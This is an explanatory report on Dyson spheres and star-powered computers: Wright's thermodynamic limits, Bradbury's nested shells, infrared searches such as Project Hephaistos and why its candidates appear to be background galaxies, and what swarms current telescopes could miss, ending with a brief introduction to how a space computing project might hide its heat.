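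Within months of proposing the idea, Dyson explained that he had meant a loose swarm of objects on separate orbits, and the term "Dyson sphere" now usually covers swarms as well as solid shells. A solid shell wouldn't work because a star exerts no overall pull on a uniform shell around it, so nothing would hold the shell in place and a small push could send it drifting into the star. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) notes that the waste heat appears whatever the construction. The panels of a swarm would also make the star flicker in a complicated way as they crossed in front of it.

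A computer powered by a whole star is far beyond present technology. Wright estimated in 2023 that all the solar panels in Earth orbit covered very roughly 0.1 square kilometres, enough to catch less than 10⁻¹⁸ of the Sun's light. If SpaceX launched all of its million planned satellites, each with about 600 square metres of panels, they would catch about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of it.

### Bradbury's nested computer

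In the late 1990s Robert Bradbury proposed using a star's whole output for computing. His "Matrioshka brain", named after Russian nesting dolls, has several shells of computers, one inside another. The innermost shell runs on starlight and sheds its waste heat outward. Each later shell runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. The outermost shell radiates at just above 2.7 K, the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, which is the faint glow left over from the early universe.

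*Reversible computing & MBrains*, a 1999 mailing-list post, explains that each shell would orbit as close to the star as it could without melting, to shorten the delays between computers. Heat-resistant materials such as titanium carbide would go on the inside, and silicon farther out. Another post from that year, *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, estimates that a single shell would use about 30% of the star's energy and a nested set 80 to 90%.

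If Bradbury was right, astronomers should look for a very large and very cold outer shell. Wright's 2023 analysis leads to a different expectation.

### How hot would the shell be?

Wright argues that a long-lived shell around a star must emit as much energy as it absorbs, because storing the star's output would soon tear any structure apart.

A star of radius R\* and surface temperature T\* emits L = 4πR\*²σT\*⁴. A shell of radius R and temperature T emits 4πR²σT⁴ from its outer surface. Setting the two equal gives

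T = T\* √(R\*/R)

A shell around the Sun at 1 AU would be at about 390 K, or 120 °C, and would shine brightest at 7.4 micrometres. To get this temperature, divide the Sun's surface temperature of 5,772 K by 14.7, the square root of 215, because Earth's distance from the Sun is 215 times the Sun's radius. At Dyson's distance of 2 AU, the shell would be at 278 K.

A rotating asteroid at 1 AU is at 278 K, over 100 degrees colder than a closed shell at the same distance. The asteroid radiates from its whole surface, which is four times the area of the disc that catches sunlight. The shell loses heat only from its outer face, because the light from its inner face warms the opposite side. A flat panel in a sparse swarm radiates from both faces, and its temperature is between the two, at about 330 K.

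The shell's temperature depends only on its size and the star, so an astronomer could not tell from the shell's total heat how much computing it was doing, just as with a solar-powered satellite.

### How much could it compute?

Entropy sets the limit on computing. Each erased bit adds at least k ln 2 of entropy, and the shell can get rid of it only by radiating it away. A blackbody emits entropy at a rate of (4/3)σT³ per square metre. Starlight therefore brings in (4/3)L/T\*, and the shell's infrared light carries out (4/3)L/T. At 1 AU, the outgoing light carries almost 15 times as much entropy as the starlight. The difference is what the computers may add, and dividing it by k ln 2 gives the greatest possible number of erasures per second:

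r = (4/3) × L/(kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T\*)

The last factor is the Carnot efficiency, the largest share of incoming energy that an engine working between T\* and T could turn into useful work. At 1 AU it is 93%.

The factor of 4/3 seems to break the Landauer limit, because it implies an average cost of only three-quarters of kT ln 2 per bit. But T is the temperature that the surface finally reaches, and some of the heat can leave at a lower effective temperature. Wright pictures a very cold radiator that warms up as the computers add heat in small steps. The first erasures are cheap because the radiator is still cold, and only the last ones cost the full kT ln 2. Every step obeys the limit. If T′ is the radiator's temperature at each step and A its area, the entropy from all the steps adds up to

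∫ (4AσT′³/T′) dT′ = (4/3)AσT³

with the sum running from zero to T. Dividing the total heat, AσT⁴, by the final temperature gives only AσT³. In a shell that runs steadily, some operations would have to release their heat into the parts of the infrared spectrum with a lower effective temperature. An ordinary computer releases all its heat at the temperature of its chips, so its maximum rate is a quarter lower.

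For a shell at 1 AU around the Sun, the formula gives 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second, or about 10⁴⁷ without the factor of 4/3. At 1,000 erasures per FLOP, that is around 10⁴⁴ FLOP a second, more than 10²³ times the speed of NVIDIA's 100-megawatt Rubin site. Reversible computers could do more operations, but they could still erase their errors no faster than r.

### Why extra material adds so little

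The table applies Wright's formulas to complete shells around the Sun. The amount of material assumes that every shell has the same thickness.

| Radius of shell | Temperature | Brightest wavelength | Erasures per second | Material (1 AU = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 AU | 1,245 K | 2.3 µm | 3.4 × 10⁴⁶ | 0.01 |
| 1 AU | 394 K | 7.4 µm | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ | 1 |
| 2 AU | 278 K | 10 µm | 1.8 × 10⁴⁷ | 4 |
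| 10 AU | 124 K | 23 µm | 4.2 × 10⁴⁷ | 100 |
| 100 AU | 39 K | 74 µm | 1.3 × 10⁴⁸ | 10,000 |

A shell of any size catches all of the star's light, so a larger shell computes faster only because it is colder. Doubling the material increases the radius by 41% and lowers the temperature by 16%, which raises the computing rate by about 20%. Doubling the rate takes roughly 16 times the material. Wright concludes that builders with limited material would stop at a fairly warm shell, which an astronomer would look for in the mid-infrared.

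At a given temperature, a fainter star needs a smaller shell, because the shell's area is proportional to the star's output. *Dyson spheres on H-R diagram* (2026) models complete shells around red dwarfs and around white dwarfs, the small hot remnants of dead stars. A 394 K shell around a red dwarf with 0.15% of the Sun's output would need 0.15% of the material of a similar shell around the Sun and would do 0.15% of the computing. The builder would complete the shell sooner but get no more computing per tonne.

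Nesting shells doesn't help a computer that works at the Landauer limit. The computing rate for one shell at temperature T₂ around a star at temperature T\* is proportional to 1/T₂ − 1/T\*. If the builder adds a hotter shell at T₁ inside it, the inner shell contributes 1/T₁ − 1/T\*, and the outer shell, which now runs on the inner shell's waste heat, contributes 1/T₂ − 1/T₁. The T₁ terms cancel, so the total doesn't change. For example, a shell at 0.1 AU inside one at 1 AU would do about a quarter of the computing, and the outer shell would do the rest.

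Bradbury's design makes more sense for inefficient computers. Today's chips use about the same energy per operation at any temperature, so the number of operations they can do depends on how much work engines can extract. One shell can never extract more work than the star's output, but the computers turn that work back into heat, and a colder shell can extract work from it again. Wright calculates that five shells at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 K would extract work equal to 3.6 times the star's output. The material needed rises steeply, since the 300 K shell alone has 123 times the area of the 1,000 K shell. If the outermost shell is complete, an astronomer sees only its heat, so nesting would move the signal to longer wavelengths.

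### Where to put a small amount of material

A builder who can make only a few satellites would get the most computing by putting them close to the star. The light a panel catches falls with the square of its distance from the star, while the computing it gets from each joule grows only as about the square root of that distance. By Wright's formula, the best distance is 1.8 times the star's radius, where a panel orbiting the Sun would be at 4,300 K. Tungsten melts at 3,700 K, so in practice the best place is as close as the hardware can survive. If a panel could work at 1,245 K, it could do 27 times as much computing at 0.1 AU as at 1 AU. At 10 AU, it would do a thirtieth as much as at 1 AU.

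Silicon can't operate at such high temperatures. Satellites like those companies are designing now keep their coolant at or below 333 K, so they would have to stay at about Earth's distance from the Sun or carry extra radiators. These satellites would shine brightest near 9 micrometres. Hardware that could work at 1,000 K would shine brightest near 3 micrometres, in the near-infrared, where the star is also bright.

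A search near 10 micrometres could find either kind. At that wavelength, a swarm that caught 1% of a Sun-like star's light would be 3.5 times as bright as the star if the swarm's temperature was 394 K, and about as bright as the star if it was 1,000 K. In visible light, the star would look only 1% dimmer.

As a swarm grows, its satellites start to shade one another. Moving them outward reduces the shading but lets more light escape through the gaps. Wright finds that satellites on random orbits can do the most computing at about 70% of the radius at which their combined area would form a complete shell. At that distance, their combined area is about twice that of a sphere of the same radius, and they catch about 87% of the starlight. Even a builder with plenty of material might therefore leave the star visible, at about an eighth of its normal brightness.

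### Less ideal machines and other purposes

Wright assumes in his formulas that the shell absorbs starlight without radiating any of its own heat back toward the star. Ordinary surfaces can't do this, because they emit light in the same directions from which they absorb it. An optical circulator can, because it has three ports and sends light entering the first out through the second, and light entering the second out through the third. Wright uses circulators to show that physics allows the ideal case, but his conclusions don't depend on them. Without circulators, the computing rate of a very warm shell would change by a few percent at most. Isolated satellites could compute up to about twice as fast as his formula gives, because they can cool from both faces.

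Real engines would also fall short of the Carnot efficiency, which an engine reaches only by working infinitely slowly. Wright tests a common formula for engines that run at maximum power, in which the efficiency is 1 − √(T/T\*). At 1 AU, the efficiency falls from 93% to 74% and the computing rate from 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ to 1.0 × 10⁴⁷, but the shell's temperature doesn't change. Nesting shells becomes harmful because each extra engine wastes some of the energy. Adding an inner shell at 0.1 AU would cut the computing rate by a further 18%.

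An astronomer who assumes that a swarm is spherical could misjudge its total power, though not its temperature. A swarm whose orbits all lie near one plane would form a disc, and if its panels all faced the star, its apparent brightness would depend on the viewing angle.

The structure's purpose can make a bigger difference. A habitat for creatures like us would be near 300 K, whatever the best temperature for computing. A shell that turned starlight into a radio beam would give off less waste heat. At 1 AU, an ideal one would be at 160 K and emit only about 3% of the star's output as infrared light, mostly around 18 micrometres.

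Builders might also want to change the star itself. AAS Nova's *Searching for Megastructures* describes simulations, published by Macy Huston and Jason Wright in 2022, in which a Dyson sphere returns some of the light to its star. The star expands and cools, the pressure on its core falls, and fusion slows, so the star lasts longer. To change the rate of fusion by 1%, the sphere must return 1.3% of the light to a star of 0.4 solar masses, or 45% to a Sun-like star. Huston and Wright, quoted on the interstellar research website Centauri Dreams, explain that moving gas carries the returned heat deep into small stars, but the heat cannot penetrate far into larger ones.

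An ordinary computing swarm would have almost no such effect, because the star is a tiny target from the swarm. *Project Hephaistos I. Upper limits on partial Dyson spheres* (2022) calculates that a 1,000 K sphere covering 90% of a Sun-like star would send 0.04% of the star's light back to it. For a complete shell at 1 AU, the figure is about 0.002%. Only mirrors or extremely hot structures would change the star enough for an astronomer to notice.

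### The case for very cold machines

Other researchers expect large computers to be as cold as possible. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky suggested in 1971 that advanced computers would shed their heat into the microwave background, according to Ćirković and Bradbury in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*. Ćirković and Bradbury argue that computing civilisations would move to the outskirts of the Galaxy, where there is less starlight to warm their machines. Lacki (2016), in *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, imagines a galaxy filled with artificial dust that absorbs all the starlight and re-emits it at no more than about a degree above the background. The dust would consist of tiny wire antennas, which can absorb as much light as natural grains with a thousand times the mass.

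Cooling the machine helps mainly by lowering the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, because a shell at 1 AU already gets 93% of the useful work out of starlight. In our part of the Galaxy, light from other stars would keep a dark object at about 4 K. Wright calculated in a 2020 review that a shell around the Sun near that temperature could erase 10⁴⁹ bits a second, a hundred times as many as one at 1 AU. But it would have a radius of about 10,000 AU and 100 million times the area. A signal would take nearly four months to cross it, compared with 17 minutes for the smaller shell.

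Garrett (2026), in *Slysh haloes*, replies that the material could be very thin. He describes sparse swarms at 5 to 28 K, which he names after V. I. Slysh, who in 1985 proposed searching for cold Dyson spheres. Around the Sun, they would orbit at roughly 100 to 3,000 AU. Garrett assumes a film that weighs 5 grams per square metre, similar to today's solar sails and about 1/400,000 as much as Dyson's shell. At 12 K, a swarm that used all of the Sun's output would need 0.4 Jupiter masses of film, and one that used as much power as humanity does now would need a fifth of the mass of Halley's comet. Below about 0.8 grams per square metre, the pressure of sunlight would blow the film away.

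Garrett accepts Wright's formulas but disagrees about which resource builders would run short of. Builders short of material should build small and hot, while those short of energy should build cold, because at 10 K each joule erases thirty times as many bits as at 300 K. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković suggested in 2016 that a civilisation could even save its energy until the universe had cooled further, but Bennett, Hanson and Riedel replied in 2019 that the universe already has plenty of room for the entropy that computing produces.

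The sparse swarms that Garrett proposes to look for are unlikely to be short of energy, because they catch at most about one part in 10,000 of their star's light. Their builders could get far more computing by moving the same film closer to the star. By Wright's formula, a panel at 1 AU does about 12,000 times as much computing as the same panel at 550 AU. The cold design makes more sense for a swarm that already catches nearly all the starlight, or for a machine that runs on a limited supply of fuel. It could also suit hardware that works only when cold. Niobium, a common superconductor, superconducts only below 9.3 K, a temperature that a simple body reaches without refrigeration about 900 AU from the Sun.

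A swarm at 12 K would need about 425 square metres of film per watt, and its glow would be strongest near 240 micrometres. At 22 micrometres, the longest wavelength WISE observed, the swarm would emit practically nothing, so a search for it would need far-infrared or submillimetre telescopes.

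## What have infrared searches of other stars found, and what would they miss?

Astronomers have looked for the waste heat of Dyson spheres since the 1980s and have not found one. The best recent candidates, seven small red stars announced in 2024, are turning out to be ordinary stars with distant galaxies behind them. The searches make it unlikely that any nearby star has a swarm capturing most of its light. A much smaller swarm could use millions of times as much energy as humanity does today and still give off no more heat than the dust around a typical star.

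### Predicting a star's infrared light

Astronomers can predict a star's infrared brightness from its visible light. The star's color gives its surface temperature, its brightness and distance give its total output, and a standard model of stellar atmospheres gives the rest of the spectrum. If a telescope records much more infrared light than the model predicts, the star has an infrared excess, and something cooler is glowing in the same spot on the sky.

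Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2022), in *Project Hephaistos I*, describe a star with a partial Dyson sphere as the sum of two spectra:

L(ν) = (1 − γ)·S(ν) + γ·L·b(ν, T)

S(ν) is the spectrum of the bare star, L is the star's total output, and b(ν, T) is the fraction of a blackbody's energy emitted at each frequency ν when the blackbody is at temperature T. The swarm captures a share γ of the starlight. If it turns all of that light into heat, γ is also the fractional luminosity, the share of the star's output that surrounding material re-emits as infrared light.

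The mid-infrared is the best place to look, because even a small swarm can outshine its star there. At 12 micrometres, a 300 K swarm capturing 1% of the starlight would be about six times as bright as a Sun-like star, but only 1.4 times as bright as a 3,500 K red dwarf. The difference is smaller for the red dwarf because a cool star emits a larger share of its energy in the infrared.

The same equation describes a thin cloud of dust at the same temperature, so a few brightness measurements aren't enough to identify a Dyson sphere. Most of the work in a search is ruling out natural explanations. Young stars still have the dusty discs they formed from, dying stars blow off dust, and planets or asteroids that collide leave debris.

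### Early searches for complete spheres

The first surveys used data from IRAS, a satellite that mapped the infrared sky in 1983 and catalogued about 250,000 sources. Richard Carrigan, a physicist at Fermilab, published the most thorough of these searches in 2009. He looked for complete spheres, which would hide their star entirely and leave only a smooth blackbody spectrum. Dust usually has a less smooth spectrum, because grains of silicate or silicon carbide emit more strongly at certain wavelengths.

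IRAS recorded spectra for about 11,000 sources, and Carrigan narrowed these to 16 that he called "somewhat interesting". One of them, IRAS 20369+5131, had an almost featureless spectrum at 376 K, but he thought it was probably a distant red giant. He concluded from brightness measurements alone that fewer than one in 10,000 IRAS sources could be complete spheres at 150 to 500 K. We can infer little about stars in general from this limit, since IRAS detected only the sources that were brightest in the infrared.

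Jun Jugaku and Shiro Nishimura checked a more representative sample, the Sun-like stars within about 80 light-years. They found no nearly complete sphere around any of the 545 they examined.

WISE, which surveyed the sky in 2010, was a thousand times more sensitive than IRAS and took pictures five times as sharp. Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, used it to search whole galaxies. They reasoned that travelling between stars is easier than building a Dyson sphere, so a civilisation able to build one would probably have spread through its galaxy. The civilisation's combined waste heat would make the galaxy look unusually red.

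WISE could resolve the shapes of about 100,000 galaxies. A search of its data produced a catalogue of the 563 reddest sources, after artefacts and nebulae were removed, partly by looking at some 76,000 pictures. No galaxy turned more than 85% of its starlight into mid-infrared light, and only 50 were consistent with more than 50%. One of the 50 is Arp 220, where dust around a burst of newly formed stars is enough to explain the infrared light.

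The result excludes galaxies in which nearly every star has been enclosed. It doesn't exclude a galaxy where a third of the starlight powers machines, because dusty spiral galaxies naturally re-emit about that much as infrared. Elliptical galaxies contain little dust, so Griffith and colleagues would expect to notice a share as small as a few percent there.

### How common could partial spheres be?

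Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University in Sweden, looks for partial spheres, which leave their stars visible. It combines data from WISE and Gaia, a European satellite that measured the distances to more than a billion stars. Astronomers need these distances to work out how bright a star should look and whether something is dimming it.

In the project's first paper, Suazo and colleagues calculated where stars with Dyson spheres would fall on charts of color against brightness, then counted the real stars in those regions. They treated every star there as a possible Dyson sphere, so each count gives an upper limit. The table shows the largest fraction of stars that could have a 300 K sphere.

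| Stars searched | Sphere captures 10% | Captures 50% | Captures 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 266,000 within 330 light-years | 1 in 150 | 1 in 5,300 | 1 in 56,000 |
| 5.2 million within 980 light-years | 1 in 21 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 12,000 |
| 290 million within 16,000 light-years | 1 in 6 | 1 in 140 | 1 in 1,200 |

The limits get weaker as the sample grows. Many distant stars are too faint for WISE to rule out a sphere around them, and the larger volume also includes star-forming regions.

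The strongest limit, that at most 1 in 56,000 stars within 330 light-years has a nearly complete sphere, is based on only five objects. All five lie in nebulae and are probably young stars much farther away than their catalogued distances, so the true number of nearly complete spheres in that range could easily be zero. The method can't distinguish a star from an ordinary one if a sphere captures less than about 1% of its light, so the upper limit for spheres that sparse is nearly 100% of stars.

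### From five million stars to seven

The second paper, *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024), looked for individual candidates, starting with about 5 million stars within 980 light-years. WISE had detected about 320,000 of these at both 12 and 22 micrometres, where a sphere would be easiest to notice.

The researchers compared each star with 220,745 models, made by adding the effects of imaginary spheres of various sizes and temperatures to measurements of 265 real stars. About 11,000 stars matched a model closely. A neural network trained on 960 labelled images then removed stars in glowing nebulae, leaving 5,732.

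Further checks removed stars that flickered, stars whose motion suggested an unseen companion, and stars that emitted a red hydrogen line that gas produces as it falls onto a young star. This left 5,137 stars, but only 368 had infrared signals at least 3.5 times as strong as the noise in both bands.

Finally, the team looked at the pictures of all 368 sources. In 328 of them, the infrared light was blended with light from a neighbouring object. Another 29 had irregular shapes, and four lay in nebulae that the network had missed. Seven stars remained, labelled A to G.

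All seven are red dwarfs, with fitted sphere temperatures of 100 to 275 K and fractional luminosities of roughly 0.07 to 0.17. Red dwarfs are faint, but given these stars' sizes and temperatures, the excess would still be between 2 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁴ watts, or 10 billion to 100 billion times the power humanity uses.

Dust did not easily explain so much heat, because debris around mature stars normally re-emits less than 1% of the starlight. Astronomers have found dustier systems around stars more like the Sun, but the few red dwarfs known to have them also emit the hydrogen line associated with youth.

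Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) examined the stars themselves in the third *Project Hephaistos* paper. They added three weaker candidates, H, I and J, that had failed the noise test, and took spectra of five of the ten with the Nordic Optical Telescope on La Palma. Four showed no hydrogen emission, and the fifth, candidate I, showed about as much as an ordinary active red dwarf. All ten had sizes and masses normal for mature stars. The spectra thus made a young star's disc unlikely, but they couldn't show whether the infrared light came from the star's surroundings or from something behind it.

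### Why WISE confused stars with galaxies

WISE had a mirror only 40 centimetres wide, so it blurred every point of light into a spot about 6 arcseconds wide at 12 micrometres and 12 arcseconds wide at 22. At the distance of candidate D, 6 arcseconds spans almost 1,300 AU, while a Dyson sphere at the fitted temperature would be less than 1 AU from the star.

Anything behind the star within that spot adds to its measured brightness. The most troublesome objects are galaxies whose dust absorbs nearly all their visible light and re-emits it in the infrared. In the extreme examples, called hot dust-obscured galaxies, gas falling into a black hole heats the dust. Such a galaxy can be too faint to see beside the star in visible-light images but still outshine it at 12 micrometres. The combined measurements then look like those of a normal star with a warm shell.

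Suazo and colleagues had estimated how many stars would line up with a red galaxy by chance. They counted about 15,000 suitably red galaxies per steradian of sky (the whole sky is 12.6 steradians), so the chance that one lies within 3.25 arcseconds of a given star is about 1.2 in 100,000. They therefore expected about two chance alignments among the roughly 200,000 stars with good detections in both infrared bands.

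In the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) explain what was wrong with this estimate. A star may be in the group with infrared detections only because of a background galaxy, so the chance of alignment should be applied to all 5 million stars, which gives about 60 alignments. The other checks would catch many of these galaxies, so the number of false candidates should be lower than 60, but alignments could still easily account for all seven candidates.

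Visual inspection identified nearly nine out of ten of the last 368 sources as blends. Other blends were bound to be too close to recognise, and they would pass every test designed to remove the obvious ones.

### Radio sources and shifted positions

The first follow-up came in 2024, when radio astronomers Tongtian Ren, Michael Garrett and Andrew Siemion found radio sources in existing surveys close to candidates A, B and G. Only about 0.5% of red dwarfs emit steady radio waves that current surveys can detect, so three out of seven was suspiciously many. Sharper radio observations then showed that the source near G was a galaxy with an active black hole, more than 5 arcseconds from the star. The WISE light was centred on the star at 3.4 and 4.6 micrometres, but on the galaxy at 12 and 22.

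Suazo and colleagues had measured a similar shift of 5.6 arcseconds for G in 2024 and called it suspicious. They had also measured shifts of 3 to 4 arcseconds for B and C, but accepted them because an earlier study had found that the positions of faint WISE sources often scattered by about 5 arcseconds.

Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, repeated the test more carefully for the other nine candidates. They used Gaia to calculate where each star had been when WISE observed it, and compared that position with the centre of the light in each WISE band. They also measured 155 ordinary red dwarfs as controls and searched deeper visible and near-infrared images for faint neighbours.

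The centre of a blurred spot can be located much more precisely than the spot's width suggests. The uncertainty is roughly

width / (2.4 × signal-to-noise ratio)

so a 6.5-arcsecond spot ten times as strong as the noise has a centre known to about 0.3 arcseconds. At 22 micrometres, where the spots are wider and most of the candidates were close to the noise, the uncertainty was often 2 arcseconds or more.

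For B, the 12-micrometre light was centred 2.8 arcseconds from the star and half an arcsecond from the radio source. For C, it was 3.7 arcseconds from the star and 0.4 arcseconds from a faint object that a near-infrared survey lists as a probable galaxy. A was harder to judge because its radio source is only about 1.3 arcseconds from the star. Its WISE positions at the two shortest wavelengths were unusually far off compared with those of the control stars, which suggests a second source that can't be separated from the star in the pictures.

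The other six gave weaker results. E, F, H and J had some signs of contamination, while D and I had almost none. A lack of radio emission doesn't rule out contamination in any of them, because Ren and colleagues found radio detections for only 12 of 144 known hot dust-obscured galaxies.

### What James Webb found

The James Webb Space Telescope takes far sharper pictures than WISE. It observed D and E in the summer of 2025, for about 18 minutes at each of three wavelengths, and also took their spectra. Zackrisson and colleagues published the results in July 2026. Each star has a galaxy about one arcsecond away in the sky.

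At 5.6 micrometres, each star supplies about 80% of the combined light of star and galaxy. At 15 micrometres, D supplies about 2% and E about 10%, and the galaxy supplies the rest. Where Webb could separate the star's light from the galaxy's, that light matched the model of a bare star. A Dyson sphere or dust disc would have been less than a hundredth of an arcsecond across, so it would have looked like part of the star.

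The spectra confirm that the second objects are galaxies. Light from D's galaxy has been travelling for more than seven billion years, and light from E's for about four and a half billion. D's galaxy resembles a hot dust-obscured galaxy. E's appears to get most of its infrared light from dust around newly formed stars, so the false alarms don't all come from one rare type of galaxy.

Candidate D had one of the cleanest results in the study of shifted positions, with no radio source and no shift larger than those of the control stars. Yet a galaxy lay one arcsecond away, too close for WISE to distinguish from the star. A clean result from the same test is therefore weak evidence that the heat from the remaining candidates comes from the stars themselves.

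The table shows the state of the evidence for all ten candidates, with the sphere temperatures and fractional luminosities listed by Korn and colleagues.

| Candidate | Fitted temperature | Fractional luminosity | Result of follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 138 K | 0.08 | Radio source 1.3 arcseconds away, probably a galaxy |
| B | 275 K | 0.07 | Strong evidence for a radio-emitting galaxy |
| C | 187 K | 0.14 | Strong evidence for a faint galaxy |
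| D | 178 K | 0.16 | Galaxy, confirmed by Webb |
| E | 180 K | 0.08 | Galaxy, confirmed by Webb |
| F | 176 K | 0.17 | Unexplained, ambiguous signs of contamination |
| G | 100 K | 0.13 | Galaxy, confirmed by radio telescopes |
| H | 130 K | 0.10 | Unexplained, possible galaxy nearby |
| I | 99 K | 0.15 | Unexplained, almost no sign of contamination |
| J | 114 K | 0.06 | Unexplained, two possible sources nearby |

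F, H, I and J have no confirmed explanation, but H, I and J are poor candidates because their infrared detections are only two to three times as strong as the noise. F has better data, but its fit is uncertain. The 2024 paper gave it a fractional luminosity of 0.03 at 137 K, compared with 0.17 at 176 K in the later table.

All three candidates examined with sharp enough telescopes have turned out to be galaxies, and Korn and colleagues now regard galaxies as the leading explanation for the whole group. If hot dust-obscured galaxies caused all seven original cases, the sky would need at least one such galaxy per two square degrees. Surveys have found only about a fifteenth as many, but they counted galaxies brighter than those needed to explain most of the candidates. Zackrisson and colleagues think fainter ones could make up the difference.

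Future searches could measure position shifts before choosing candidates, though this would still miss cases like D. GREX-PLUS, a proposed Japanese-led telescope, would take images with a resolution of 1 to 2 arcseconds at 5 to 8 micrometres in the 2030s. Until such a survey exists, each candidate will need its own observation with a large telescope.

### Real spheres that the filters would reject

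The filters that remove false alarms could also remove a real Dyson sphere. Suazo and colleagues acknowledge that rejecting variable stars would exclude a swarm with panels large enough to make its star flicker. A complete sphere would hide its star from Gaia, so it would never enter the sample. WISE is also insensitive to swarms much colder than 100 K, such as those Garrett proposes to look for.

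The minimum detectable output also rises with distance. At 980 light-years, the edge of the second Hephaistos survey, a 300 K swarm would need to radiate about 2 × 10²⁴ watts, or about 0.5% of the Sun's output, to reach the standard detection limit of WISE at 22 micrometres. At 98 light-years, it would need to radiate a hundredth as much.

For the nearest stars, the main problem is the star's own light. If astronomers can predict and measure a Sun-like star's 12-micrometre brightness well enough to notice a 5% excess, a 300 K swarm would have to capture about 0.008% of the starlight, or 3 × 10²² watts, to be detected. Detecting a swarm that captures less requires separating its light from the star's, and dust then becomes the next obstacle.

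### How much warm dust do other stars have?

Comets and colliding asteroids have left a thin cloud of dust, called zodiacal dust, in the inner solar system. It re-emits about 10⁻⁷ of the Sun's output, or 4 × 10¹⁹ watts, mostly in the mid-infrared. Astronomers measure the dust around other stars in units called zodis. One zodi is as much dust as the solar system has in the region where a planet could have liquid water.

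The HOSTS survey, which Steve Ertel and colleagues published in 2020, measured the dust around 38 nearby stars. It used the Large Binocular Telescope in Arizona, which can combine the light from its two mirrors so that the waves from the star cancel. Light from just beside the star remains, so the instrument can measure a faint glow around it.

Ten of the 38 stars had a clear excess. The measurement error for a typical Sun-like star was 48 zodis, so a reliable detection would need about 140. Ertel and colleagues combined the whole sample and estimated that the median Sun-like star has about 3 zodis of dust, and no more than 27 with 95% confidence. About a fifth of stars have much more.

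Webb has since set a stricter limit for Alpha Centauri A, the nearest Sun-like star, 4.3 light-years away. Charles Beichman and colleagues reported in 2025 that they saw no dust cloud around the star, and that Webb's images would have shown one 5 to 8 times as bright as the Sun's. Few other stars will allow such a sensitive test, which is possible here because the star is so close that Webb can look for dust well inside the distance of Jupiter's orbit.

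### What could hide at each limit?

A swarm of machines as far from its star as Earth is from the Sun would be about as warm as zodiacal dust, so the dust limits also apply roughly to machines. The table converts each limit to watts, then to multiples of the 2 × 10¹³ watts that humanity uses. The last column assumes the efficiency of a 2026 Rubin site, 3.5 × 10¹² useful 8-bit operations per joule.

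| Limit | Power | Times humanity's energy use | FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Hephaistos paper, 1% of a Sun-like star's light | 4 × 10²⁴ W | 200 billion | 10³⁷ |
| A 5% excess at 12 micrometres | 3 × 10²² W | 2 billion | 10³⁵ |
| HOSTS, one typical Sun-like star (140 zodis) | 5 × 10²¹ W | 300 million | 2 × 10³⁴ |
| Webb, Alpha Centauri A (5–8 zodis) | 3–5 × 10²⁰ W | 15–23 million | 1–2 × 10³³ |
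| Dust like the Sun's (1 zodi) | 4 × 10¹⁹ W | 2 million | 10³² |

Even Webb's search around Alpha Centauri A could have missed a swarm using 15 million times as much energy as humanity. Around a more typical target of the HOSTS survey, a swarm could use hundreds of millions of times as much energy as humanity and still be missed. A swarm that gave off only as much heat as the dust around the Sun could complete 13,000 training runs of 10²⁸ FLOP every second, each far larger than the draft treaty would allow.

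At Earth's distance from a Sun-like star, such a swarm would need about 28 billion square kilometres of panels. That is 55 times the surface area of Earth, or almost 50 trillion of SpaceX's planned satellites. Even so, the panels would block only a ten-millionth of the starlight.

More sensitive telescopes would lower the first four limits in the table, but dust would still make the result hard to interpret. If astronomers measured 4 zodis around a star, the source could be 4 zodis of dust, or 3 zodis of dust and a swarm with 2 million times humanity's energy use. The amount of dust varies too much from star to star for astronomers to predict it and subtract it.

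Other measurements might distinguish dust from panels. Small silicate grains produce a broad emission peak near 10 micrometres that flat panels would lack, and dust reflects more visible light than dark panels would. But the spectrum would have to be accurate enough to reveal the panels' small, smooth contribution beneath the dust's emission, around a star thousands of times brighter than both.

A growing society could also go unnoticed for a long time under these limits. At the 1% annual growth that Dyson assumed, humanity would take about 1,450 years to use as much power as zodiacal dust emits, and another 1,150 years to reach 1% of the Sun's output, the level at which the first Hephaistos paper begins to set useful limits.

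### A single machine instead of a swarm

A compact machine would be easier to distinguish from dust because it would appear as a point of light, while a dust cloud spreads its light around the star. In August 2024, Webb recorded a point source of 3.5 millijanskys about 1.5 arcseconds from Alpha Centauri A. Beichman and colleagues think it may be a giant planet. Webb did not detect it in two later attempts, perhaps because its orbit had taken it too close to the star.

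A machine at 300 K with the same brightness would radiate 2 × 10¹⁹ watts, a million times humanity's energy use. That is half the power emitted by zodiacal dust, and at most a fifteenth of the power from the smallest dust cloud the same observations could have revealed. The machine would have to be about 120,000 kilometres across, nearly as wide as Jupiter, so astronomers might well mistake it for a planet at first.

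Farther from the star, the glare fades and Webb could in theory detect much fainter sources. At its best sensitivity, it could detect a 300 K machine radiating 3 × 10¹⁵ watts at the distance of Alpha Centauri in a three-hour exposure. The machine would be about 1,500 kilometres across and use about 170 times as much energy as humanity. One Webb image covers the space within about 50 AU of the star.

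As in the solar system, astronomers would need a second image to tell the machine from background objects. Alpha Centauri moves across the sky by 3.7 arcseconds a year, so they could see within a few months whether the point was moving with the star. A machine of this power is the smallest that an existing telescope could plausibly find around another star. At 2026 efficiency, it would finish a 10²⁸ FLOP training run about once a second.

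## Could a project in space cool, redirect, store or disguise its heat?

The detection limits given so far assume that the owner does nothing to hide. An owner who wanted to keep a project secret could run its radiators colder, point them away from the searcher's telescopes, absorb the heat in ice, or put the computers beside another warm object. All of these methods can work within the solar system, mostly far from the Sun and for limited power, but nearly all of them fail at the scale of a star.

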